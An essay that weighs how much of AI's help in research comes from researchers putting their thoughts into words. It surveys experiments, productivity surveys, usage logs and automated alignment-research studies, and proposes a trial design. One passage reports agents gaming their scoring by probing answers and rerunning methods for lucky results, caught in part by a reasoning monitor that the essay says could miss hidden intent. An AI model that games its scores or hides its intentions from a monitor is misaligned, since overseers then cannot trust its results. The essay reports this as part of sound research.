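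The second experiment fixed this by testing 667 people on three easy problems before anyone had AI, and using the results to decide whom to exclude. The controls also got a sidebar with solutions they had already seen, and lost it before the last three problems, just as the other group lost AI. The gap shrank, but people who had used AI still solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the controls (d = −0.20). The AI group skipped 10% and the controls 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report that the broad pattern also held in the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension.

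So participants' unaided reasoning was slightly worse after the help. But GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply, putting almost nothing into words. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether putting problems into words helps. It shows what happens when AI supplies the answers and its users explain nothing, which is one extreme of how researchers use it.

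If putting their thoughts into words for the AI helped people only while it was available, losing it would have returned them to the controls' level. They fell below the controls, so something else must have happened. The simplest explanation is that they had less practice. In the second experiment, the controls had worked out 11 problems by themselves before the final three, while many people in the AI group had copied answers from the AI. Liu and colleagues also think that AI gets people used to immediate answers, so they give up sooner when none arrives.

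People used the assistant in different ways, and those in the second experiment reported afterwards how they had used it. The table shows how each group did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| | People | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI, mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
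| Had AI, said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

The people who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results don't establish that working through a problem with it is harmless and copying from it is not. People who ignored the AI (bottom row) beat the controls by 12 points, though they can't have learned anything from it. They were presumably already better at fractions or more willing to make an effort. The groups had scored similarly on three easy problems at the start, but most people got those right, so the scores couldn't reveal much about who would manage the difficult ones.

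The participants who asked for hints are the most relevant group for judging how much of the help comes from the human thinking aloud, because asking for a hint usually requires some idea of where one is stuck. They showed no lasting advantage over people who had worked alone. This fits the view that any benefit of explaining a problem is mostly limited to that problem, which the weak delayed results for self-explanation in mathematics also suggest. The result doesn't establish that view, because nobody recorded how much these participants explained.

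Liu and colleagues caution against reading their results as evidence about all tasks, and research differs from their fraction task in most of the ways that matter here. People get better at fractions within minutes of practice, so someone who copies 11 answers misses 11 chances to learn. A researcher who has programmed for ten years loses little by letting an agent write one more plotting function. The online participants earned the same few dollars whether they solved a problem or skipped it, whereas a researcher usually wants the result. No assistant has the solution to a research problem loaded in advance, so the researcher has to explain at least part of the problem.

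The experiment more closely matches some of what researchers do. Pasting in an error message with "fix this" resembles typing "answer?", and agents that find their own context make such prompts more useful. A doctoral student who relies on these prompts while still learning to debug would miss the same kind of practice as the people who copied answers to fraction problems. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who had GPT-4's help during math practice later did worse without it. A version built to act as a tutor reduced the harm but did not remove it.

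Experts may lose persistence too. METR's developers had a median of ten years' experience and were working on their own projects, yet some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. They may just have been waiting until they could use it again. But if people used to AI give up more easily without it, a control group of such people performs worse than the silent baseline it is supposed to represent. The measured gain from AI then includes the effect of their discouragement, which is neither the AI's work nor a benefit of the researcher's own thinking.

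## What researchers report and what records of their AI use show

Most of the evidence about AI help in research comes from asking people how much it helps or from counting what they ask an assistant to do. Both methods can cover far more people than a trial, but without a control group, neither can separate the AI's work from the improvement in the user's own thinking. They can show how often researchers use AI in ways that could let them benefit from putting their thoughts into words.

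### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also used three questions to measure how much more value respondents thought they produced with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. In one, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

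When people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have left undone, their speed can increase more than the value of their work. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours, or 10% of the working week, on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand, and works at the usual pace for the rest of the week. Measured by how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, the academic worked 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the week was no more valuable than any other. METR expected this to be common, and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

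The human share can change completely depending on the measure. Suppose that during the same 40-hour week the academic also wrote a careful prompt about the main project, and that writing it saved two hours of confusion. The website saved 116 hours, so those two hours are less than 2% of the time saved, but they account for all of the added value because the website added none.

METR lists no questions or topics about what writing the request contributed. Respondents also have to imagine for themselves how they would work without AI. With the invented times from the four-way example, someone who imagines working in silence would say that AI made them twice as fast, and someone who imagines writing careful notes would say 1.7 times. Only the first answer includes the benefit of writing the brief, and the survey results don't show which kind of answer a respondent gave.

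METR doubts that the gains are as large as people reported. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR's best guess is that they lowered their answers because they knew of its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much time AI saves, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Of the other five, it was suspicious of two and lacked the information to judge two more. The last seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspects that this raised the quantity of output more than its value.

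The sample is also a problem. Excluding METR's own staff and contacts, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI were presumably more likely to respond.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. They evidently think the tools help more than a notebook would, but probably few of them have spent a month writing full briefs that no one would read, so they can't compare the two well. METR also considers these answers weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries and because employers get most of the value of their employees' work.

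### How much time scientists think they save

Other surveys give very different totals. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic partners, more than 600 scientists reported saving just under 7 hours a week on average. OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists in a program that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. They estimated that the same work at the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

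The table converts the estimates into hours saved in a 40-hour week, assuming each multiple applies to the whole week. The last column assumes that two of those hours come from the scientist thinking better because of what they wrote to the AI.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Hours saved in a 40-hour week | Share due to writing, if it saves 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 600 scientists | Just under 7 hours saved a week | 7 | 29% |
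| 251 scientists with free ChatGPT | 1.9 times as long without AI | 36 | 6% |
| 349 technical workers | 3 times as fast with AI | 80 | 2.5% |

The groups did different work and answered different questions, so their estimates needn't agree. The 1.9 is an average over eight kinds of work, some of which may take up little of the week. But the same two hours can be more than a quarter of the gain or a fortieth of it, depending on which estimate we use. If people overestimate the total gain, dividing by their estimate will make the human share look too small.

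The scientists in OpenAI's program were also enthusiastic about AI, since they had applied for more access to it and then chosen to answer a survey about it. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

The scientists estimated that writing research software would take 2.83 times as long without AI and administration 1.35 times as long, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), another Chinese report on the study. For developing ideas, 许 gives about twice as long. So they think AI saves them the most time on coding, where it can do nearly all of the work, but also roughly halves the time they need for ideas, where more of the thinking could be their own.

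The surveyed researchers rarely seem to have credited AI with making them think more clearly. Nearly all expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and OpenAI categorized 367 reasons from their written answers. 智东西 reports that 52% were about finishing research tasks faster, 23% about finding more promising questions, and 14% about exploring a wider range of questions. Any mention of the benefit of having to explain a problem is probably in the remaining 11%. This is only weak evidence that the benefit is small, because OpenAI asked about the future of a field rather than the respondent's own reasoning. People may also fail to notice the benefit. Gowers found the flaw in GPT-5's counterexample while writing an account of it, and we know this only because he mentioned it.

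### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

Records of AI use don't depend on anyone's memory. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in OpenAI's program. To protect privacy, they looked only at the labels an automated classifier gave each message for the kind of research activity.

More than half of the average scientist's research messages were for reading and acquiring knowledge (27.7%) or writing and communication (26.9%), according to EconoTimes. Scientists asked the AI to carry out a whole piece of research by itself in only 0.4% of messages.

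About 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, but 智东西 reports that three such messages were enough for a scientist to be counted. The average scientist sent about 319 research messages during the five-week study, so three messages would be about 1% of that total.

In about 35% of the messages about ideas, the scientist gave ChatGPT a specific question to help with, and in about 36% they asked it to improve an idea they already had. In another 23%, they asked it to propose the research question, and the rest fitted none of these descriptions. So in roughly seven out of ten of these messages, the scientist had already done some of the thinking. Liao and colleagues point out that this depends on the stage of the work. Scientists developing a particular question usually brought it themselves, while those looking for a new direction often asked the AI what to investigate.

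A researcher can bring a question to an AI without explaining it. Pasting in a one-sentence hypothesis and asking "Is this hypothesis testable?" counts as asking the AI to improve an idea, and so does writing a page on why the hypothesis matters and which rival explanations could account for the same data. Only writing the page resembles what people did in the experiments on self-explanation.

Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI counted a follow-up when the next research message in the same conversation came within seven days and asked for clarification, checking or revision. The rate was highest for writing, at 38%, and was 34% for both research software and analyzing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more scientific expertise.

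The follow-up rate doesn't reliably measure how much the humans were thinking. "Make it shorter" counts as a follow-up, and so does a paragraph explaining why the third step of a proof fails. Someone who tests the AI's code on their own computer and finds nothing wrong has checked it carefully without sending any message. Many follow-ups must also be responses to poor answers. In the same program's survey, the most common difficulty was the time spent checking and correcting output, named by 45.4% of respondents. Writing a correction may clarify the scientist's own view, but part of that benefit only makes up for trouble the AI caused.

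### How scientists use Claude

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. An automated classifier again assigned the labels, but to whole sessions rather than messages. The table compares each kind of work's share of sessions with its estimated share of scientists' research time. The figures for writing come from PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), and the rest come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

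| | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing is prominent in both companies' records. The biggest difference is that ideas seem to play a much smaller part in Claude sessions than in OpenAI's data. Two thirds of scientists use ChatGPT for ideas, compared with 4.2% of Claude sessions. Both figures could be true of the same people, since a scientist can discuss ideas every week and still spend most sessions on data and drafts.

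The 4.2% is also probably too low. The classifier gave each session a single task, so if a scientist spent an hour cleaning data and ten minutes wondering aloud what the data meant, the session would probably count as data cleaning. The company suggests this explanation, and also that some scientists prefer to develop ideas on their own or think current AI isn't good at it. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a research product, the share was 8%.

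The labels are only moderately accurate. PyTorchKR reports a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers. The classifier got the field right 83% of the time but the specific task only 69%, or 64% when the transcript didn't contain the label's wording. Mistaking one kind of data analysis for another doesn't affect the table, because its categories are broad, but it does make the figures for single tasks less certain. Drafting manuscripts was the most common single task, at 18.6% of Claude sessions.

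### Who supplies the reasoning

To estimate how much these uses could involve a verbalization benefit, we have to sort them by who does most of the reasoning. The user does most of it when asking the AI to refine an idea, check an argument, or correct an answer for a stated reason. The AI does most of it when it writes code, searches the literature, summarizes papers, or produces a draft. Neither company sorted its records this way, and some of their categories could include both kinds of use. A data analysis request, for example, could be "plot column B by year" or three paragraphs from the user about why two regressions disagree.

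Requests for help with writing are common and the hardest to classify. Scientists who paste in a finished paragraph and ask for better English have already put their thoughts into words, as they would have without AI. The AI saves them editing time and doesn't change the benefit they get from verbalizing. But scientists who give the AI a few notes and ask for a draft skip some of the writing they would otherwise have done. If writing helps people notice gaps in their reasoning, these scientists lose that help. The verbalization benefit is then negative compared with how they used to work, even though the draft may save hours.

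Requests for help with reading are just as mixed. The published categories don't separate people who ask for a summary of a paper from those who explain a difficult passage in their own words and ask whether they have it right.

### Turning usage into a share of the gain

We can still calculate what the records would imply under some assumptions. For sessions in Claude's general interface, we assume that users bring their own question or idea as often as ChatGPT's users do, in 71% of cases. Sessions in which scientists work on their own ideas would then be 71% of 4.2%, or 3% of all sessions. We also assume that every session saves the same amount of time, that half of the saving in these 3% comes from the scientist's own writing, and that writing contributes nothing in other sessions. The verbalization benefit would then be 1.5% of the total gain.

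The least plausible of these assumptions is that nobody explains anything while analyzing data or writing code. If we instead use the follow-up rate and assume that scientists explain their reasoning in 31.8% of the remaining sessions, the share of sessions with real explaining rises to 34% and the verbalization benefit rises to 17% of the gain. The follow-up rate almost certainly counts too many sessions, because many follow-ups must be requests like "make it shorter", but it also misses anyone who wrote a full brief and got a good answer the first time.

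The assumption that all sessions are worth the same is also doubtful. EconoTimes reports that in a survey of 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, respondents ranked developing ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results. If a session about ideas is worth ten times as much as any other, these sessions account for 30% of the value, although they make up only 4.2% of the total number. The table shows how the result changes with each assumption.

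| Sessions in which the scientist explains their reasoning | What a session is worth | Human share if writing gives half the gain in those sessions | Human share if writing gives three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those about the scientist's own ideas (3%) | All equal | 1.5% | 2% |
| Only those about the scientist's own ideas (3%) | Ideas worth 10 times as much | 11% | 16% |
| Those, plus 31.8% of the rest (34%) | All equal | 17% | 25% |

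The three-quarters figure is the unreliable estimate from Schimpf's goal-setting trial, and the one-half figure is a guess. If the true fraction is zero, every number in the last two columns would be zero.

These figures could also be too high because they leave out the harm from writing less, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose scientists who let the AI draft a manuscript lose a tenth of the time the draft saves to missed errors and muddled arguments. Drafting makes up 18.6% of sessions, so the loss would be 1.9% of the total gain, more than the 1.5% in the first row.

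The calculation is therefore useful mainly for ruling out extreme claims. For writing to account for most of the gain, scientists would have to explain their reasoning in far more sessions than the records suggest, or those sessions would have to help far more than the others. Both are possible, since a single conversation that exposes a bad hypothesis could help a researcher more than a year of assistance with plots.

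Another problem with counting messages is that requests differ greatly in size. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for each task that scientists gave its models in June and July 2026. Among the fifth of scientists who used AI most in their field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among the others. If those tasks each took exactly four hours and the rest took ten minutes, 7% of a heavy user's requests would account for 64% of the work.

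It isn't clear how this affects the human share. The AI saves more time on a large task, which makes the user's contribution a smaller part of the total. But people probably write their most careful briefs for large tasks, because a misunderstanding could waste an afternoon. A scientist who asks for a four-hour analysis has to decide which comparisons matter and what result would be surprising, and may realize in the process that the analysis can't answer the question.

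The companies could reduce much of this uncertainty without anyone reading private messages. A classifier that can recognize a request for data analysis could also record the message's length and whether the user gave reasons, stated a suspicion or explained why an earlier attempt failed. Comparing those labels with the kind of task would replace the weakest guess in the calculation, which is how often researchers explain anything. It wouldn't show whether explaining helped them, because the logs don't record how the same person would have done without it.

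## Evaluating AI-assisted alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to detect when they don't. AI agents now do some of this research with almost no human conversation, planning and running experiments for days. People who say so little to an AI can't gain much from putting their thoughts into words, so these runs show roughly what AI contributes without that benefit. Thinking aloud could help more in theoretical work, where researchers mostly use AI to talk through their ideas.

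### Agents that run their own experiments

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments with little human input. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine of them, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working on how a weak AI model can teach a stronger one. This stands in for the harder problem of how people could supervise AI more capable than they are. The weak model labels examples, for instance by picking the better of two chatbot answers, and the strong model trains on those labels, mistakes included. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers, from 0% if it ends up no better than the weak model to 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

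Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents somewhat. They started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and they could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, which let them tune their methods to the test. But hardly any of the rise from 23% to 97% can have come from people thinking more clearly as they typed, because nobody was discussing the problem with the agents.

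People gave each agent a starting direction. One was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight. In a comparison run without directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered just under three times as much as the researchers had, or at most 69%. The directions were only a few deliberately vague phrases, but they seem to account for at least 28 points of the 74-percentage-point gap between the researchers and the agents with directions. Each condition had only one team of nine agents, so some of the difference could be luck.

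This is an instruction benefit, since the directions helped the AI do better work. The people who wrote the directions took no part in the later experiments, so even if writing a phrase like "reweight the data" had sharpened their thinking, that couldn't have raised the score.

More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the study, that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. They also did much worse when they started from a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, many of which sounded principled but failed in practice. These observations come from development runs rather than full-scale tests, but they suggest that writing a careful brief can help the writer while making the agent that reads it perform worse.

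The humans did most of their thinking before the run began. They chose a problem with a single measure of success, picked the datasets, and balanced the right and wrong answers so that a question's difficulty wouldn't give its answer away. Defining success can expose confusion in one's goals, as writing a brief can. The humans may have benefited from putting their thinking into words at that stage, but nobody measured this.

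The agents' methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. Their best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding worse. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, but the result improved by only half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was their overly simple way of getting the larger model's own judgments, rather than the idea itself. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they started with.

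### What a researcher's written idea added

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a larger study that August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores on several public tests and tried again. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

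The human comparison involved 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten problems. They proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score across several runs, while six researchers' methods closed an average of 20%.

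The researchers never saw their scores and couldn't revise anything, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The comparison also lacks a baseline in which researchers worked without putting their thinking into words. They had to fill in a structured form with their training objective, data sources and data generation method, so they already had whatever benefit comes from writing a full brief. They could also use AI to find papers and write up the idea, as long as the concept was their own.

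The study then gave those briefs to agents in thirty new runs, one researcher's idea per run, with instructions to implement the idea faithfully before improving or abandoning it. In thirty other runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs performed about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, teams whose five agents each received a different human idea did no better than teams that received none. The different ideas made the search more varied at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

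On these problems, a careful brief from an experienced person added little or nothing to what the agents could do by themselves. This seems to conflict with the April result, where vague directions helped a lot, but the August agents used a stronger model and began with a survey of published methods, so they could probably find many of the researchers' ideas without help. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

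The result doesn't show that human thinking was useless, because both sets of agents were reading papers that people had written. It also can't show whether writing the briefs improved the researchers' own reasoning, since they did no further work on the problem after submitting the briefs.

The August study also had more success with a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and tested more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through the company's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, so the 65% figure may exaggerate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

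### Why such runs are hard to study

The August agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than anyone could check by replicating them. Chen and colleagues made the agents write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, so that people could follow the idea and the agents couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another AI checked each paper against the code. These steps help, but someone still has to decide which papers to read. A researcher who uses an AI to search the records will mostly find the kinds of problem they thought to ask about.

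A run's score can also keep rising after the run has stopped producing research. In the April study, some agents worked out the correct labels by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which one raised their score. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries, but none of them had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of those 39, the agent had only rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier result, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The monitor read the agents' written reasoning, so it could miss an agent that left its intentions out.

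A run can go wrong even if the AI agents don't cheat, because the score may not measure what the researcher wanted. People often notice this only after seeing a high-scoring result, and then have to restate the goal. Restating it is human reasoning in words, and it may improve the next run a great deal. A study that records only the final score and the hours the agents worked will attribute that improvement to the AI.

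Wen's team spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them themselves. They expect some future ideas to be much harder to verify, in which case more of the human effort will come after the AI has finished.

### Research that people can check only by thinking about it

Both studies used problems with a score. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this kind of work is the easiest to automate, because people can tell whether it succeeded. Most empirical alignment research is harder to score, but experiments can still show an idea to be wrong, as in ordinary science. In conceptual research, such as working out what could go wrong with a future system or what it means for a system to have goals, no experiment can settle a claim, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith cites long-running disagreements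 in philosophy and politics as evidence that people aren't very good at judging such work. He hopes that automated empirical research will lead to better ways to check conceptual research.

Researchers are most likely to benefit from putting their thoughts into words in conceptual work, where that benefit is also hardest to detect. A program written by an agent is clearly the agent's work, but when a theorist and a model discuss an argument for two hours, both contribute to it, and a reader of the resulting essay can't tell who had the idea. The transcript helps only a little, because the theorist's best thought may have come from reading the model's reply or from writing the question before it.

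In 2024, alignment theorists often complained that language models could help with code but responded to theoretical ideas by agreeing and summarizing what the theorist had just said. Someone who types pages of argument to such a model, skims the replies and keeps typing is using it as a rubber duck, and nearly all of any progress they make is their own.

Opinions of AI assistance in agent foundations, which studies goal-directed systems mathematically, were still mixed in 2026. In a March discussion, *ai for agent foundations etc*, one researcher describes a colleague who tried to hand a problem to a model about once a day. The models worked best as an improved search engine for known facts. They could also often write useful code and occasionally complete a proof by combining known facts, but they were almost always useless for anything novel.

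A few months later, *What comes with cheap math?* gives a more favorable account. Its author spent two months working with Claude Opus 4.8 on a mathematical model of when people can justifiably trust AI, and felt able to "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new way. But the author wasn't sure this was faster than working without AI, because their attention had moved from the mathematics to the intuitions behind it.

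Claude wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but Lean can't check whether a theorem matches its intended meaning or whether an unintended assumption makes it trivial. Several times the author found big gaps between a claim in English and what Lean had verified. To judge the results properly, the author began writing them out by hand, "like paraphrasing someone's argument to be sure you've understood it", and expected a rough draft to take at least two more weeks.

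This is self-explanation, and most of it comes after the AI's work. A trial that measured time only until the proofs were finished would miss the weeks of self-explanation that follow. Grading the eventual paper would include them, but might credit the AI with an understanding that the author gained only by writing.

Pixton (2026), a mathematician, also distinguishes technical help from understanding. Models handle his coding easily. He thinks 2026 was the year some conversations with them became a net benefit to his mathematical understanding, though still a fairly small one. These are only a few people's impressions, which may already have changed with newer models.

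Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear whether productivity gains from AI differ between safety teams and other teams, and recommend that companies find out. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because its success is harder to measure.

Regular staff surveys have been proposed as one of the easier ways to evaluate AI-assisted research. A survey could reveal a difference between teams, but not what caused it. Suppose a theory team and an engineering team both say that AI makes them 1.5 times as productive. The theorists might get much of that gain from talking problems through with the AI, while the engineers might get nearly all of theirs from handing work over to it. The same answer would have quite different implications for how much of each team's work could be automated.

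### What goes wrong if the AI gets all the credit

Suppose ten safety researchers with AI produce as much as 20 working in silence without it, and two researchers' worth of the extra output comes from the ten thinking better because they write to the AI. The AI itself then contributes eight researchers' worth of work, but an evaluator credits it with ten.

The company then plans to run ten times as much AI. Even if the AI's own work grows tenfold, from 8 researchers' worth to 80, the gain from people thinking more clearly stays at 2, because there are still only ten people. The evaluator multiplies both gains by ten and forecasts 110 researchers' worth of output (10 + 100), but the company gets 92 (10 + 2 + 80).

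An evaluator who attributes the whole gain to the AI will overestimate what a smaller team can produce, because part of the gain depends on skilled people staying involved. If five of the ten people leave, the evaluator expects the remaining five plus the AI to produce 15 researchers' worth of work. But the benefit from writing halves along with the team, so they produce at most 14. If the AI's share also depended on having ten people to direct and check it, the total could fall to 10.

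Carlsmith gives a reason such a mistake would matter more in alignment than in most fields. If AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety research still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans may run out of time. A developer who overestimates how much safety work AI will automate might wrongly believe that safety research will keep pace.

The error may be small, however, because the usage records suggest that explaining one's reasoning accounts for a small part of the total gain under most assumptions, though all the estimates are rough. For problems with a clear score, the agents' results are better evidence than any attempt to split a human's gain between the AI and thinking aloud, since people said so little during the runs. The risk of error is greatest when someone uses the gain measured in conversations about theory to predict what agents could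 do without the theorists. An evaluation can also give the AI too little credit if writing the brief committed the researcher to a wrong assumption.

One could reply that a real gain is worth having whatever its source. A team leader deciding whether to pay for an assistant needs to know how much more the team will get done, but doesn't need to know why. The reply is stronger if people write careful briefs only because something will answer them, as may have been true of Dan Q.

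Knowing the total gain from an assistant helps a team decide whether to buy it, but not whether to change who does the thinking. A team might move from long conversations to agents that need one line of instruction, hand a whole project to AI, or ask everyone to fill in a form before starting an experiment. For the same total gain, any of these changes could be a good or bad idea, depending on how much of the gain came from researchers thinking aloud.

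### An experiment that could separate the parts

Chan and colleagues propose randomized trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. With three more conditions, such a trial could also measure how much of the AI's apparent help comes from the person thinking aloud, which METR's comparison of two models couldn't do.

The task could be to read a report on an alignment experiment and explain why its conclusion doesn't follow. If the organizers plant the flaws, they have an answer key even though finding the flaws takes conceptual reasoning. Everyone gets the same total time, including any time spent writing. The graders don't know which condition each answer came from, and the answers follow a fixed format so that their style doesn't reveal which ones an AI helped write.

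The scores in this table are invented.

| Condition | What the person does | What the AI does | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Works alone without writing anything but the answer | Nothing | 50 |
| Written brief | Fills in a structured brief, then works alone | Nothing | 54 |
| Question-asker | Writes the brief to a simple program in the style of ELIZA | Only asks general questions | 55 |
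| Strong model | Writes the brief, then works with the model | Reads the brief and helps | 70 |
| Strong model, another person's brief | Works with the model without writing a brief | Reads someone else's brief and helps | 67 |
| Model alone | Nothing | Reads the same briefs and answers | 62 |

People who use the strong model with a brief they wrote themselves score 20 points higher than people who work in silence. Writing the brief adds 4 points when there is no AI, or 20% of that gain. The two groups that use the strong model differ by 3 points, or 15% of the gain. The model has a full brief in both groups, so this difference comes mainly from having written the brief oneself. Adding a question-asker to the written brief raises the score by 1 point, which is the combined effect of having an audience and being asked questions.

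In the bottom row, the AI scores 62 on its own, 8 points below the 70 that an evaluator would forecast by crediting it with the whole gain. The person's writing accounts for 3 of those points, and whatever else the person did, such as rejecting a bad suggestion, accounts for the other 5.

The group with another person's brief would be the hardest to run. Its members shouldn't see the brief, because reading a good explanation can teach people nearly as much as producing one. They also have to tell the model what they want without explaining the problem in their own words, so the organizers might restrict them to short commands. That could make them work less well with the model for reasons unrelated to thinking, which would inflate the 3-point difference. A brief that approaches the problem in a way they find unnatural would have the same effect.

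The model-alone condition also includes human reasoning, since a person wrote the brief. The organizers could run the model again with only the original report, without needing more participants. The difference between the two scores would show how much the brief helped the AI. The August study suggests that the brief might help almost not at all when the model can find the main idea itself.

### How many people it would take

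The number of participants depends on the size of the effect the experiment is meant to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An effect of 0.5 requires about 64 people per group, after a small correction, and an effect of 0.3 requires about 175. The model-alone condition needs no participants because it uses the briefs from the written-brief group. The other five groups need 320 people in total for the larger effect and 875 for the smaller one.

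Planning for the smaller effect is safer. Self-explanation's average effect of 0.55 probably comes partly from extra study time, which this design rules out. The written questions in Schimpf's goal-setting trial seemed to help less than half as much.

Multiple comparisons and disagreement among graders often increase the required sample size further. The organizers would want to make several comparisons, and each one adds another chance of a false positive. With four comparisons, the standard remedy is to test each at the 1.25% significance level instead of 5%. Graders also disagree, especially about conceptual work. If half the variation in scores is grading noise, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations shows up as about 0.35.

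| True effect | People per group, one comparison | With four comparisons | One comparison, if half the variation is grading noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | about 90 | about 125 |
| 0.3 | 175 | about 250 | about 350 |

Detecting a benefit from writing the brief is also easier than measuring its share of the gain. Suppose the strong model raises scores by one standard deviation, and writing the brief accounts for 0.2 standard deviations of that. With 64 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of writing would run from about −0.15 to 0.55, so the share could be negative or more than half. With 175 per group, the interval would run from about zero to 0.4, which would rule out little beyond the claim that writing accounts for most of the gain.

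Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, one eight-hour task per person would cost about $384,000 for 320 people and just over $1 million for 875, before paying any graders. Recruiting that many researchers may be harder than paying them, since the study used only 28. Machine-learning engineers or graduate students would be easier to recruit, but they might gain more from a structured brief than people who already question every step of an argument.

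### Cheaper versions

An experiment needs fewer people if each person works under every condition, because differences in ability between people then matter less. If a person's scores on two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.5, and about 90 to detect an effect of 0.3. The design saves less working time than people. With five conditions, those 90 people do 450 tasks, roughly half as many as with separate groups. Research tasks also vary a lot in what they require, so the correlation could be lower. If it is only 0.2, the experiment needs about 50 people for the larger effect and 140 for the smaller one.

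Someone who has already found a flaw can't discover it again, so each person needs a different task for each condition, and the organizers have to rotate the tasks so that the easy ones don't all fall under one condition. Habits are harder to deal with, because people may go on composing briefs in their heads during the silent task. Putting the silent task first for everyone avoids this, but then practice improves scores on all the later tasks.

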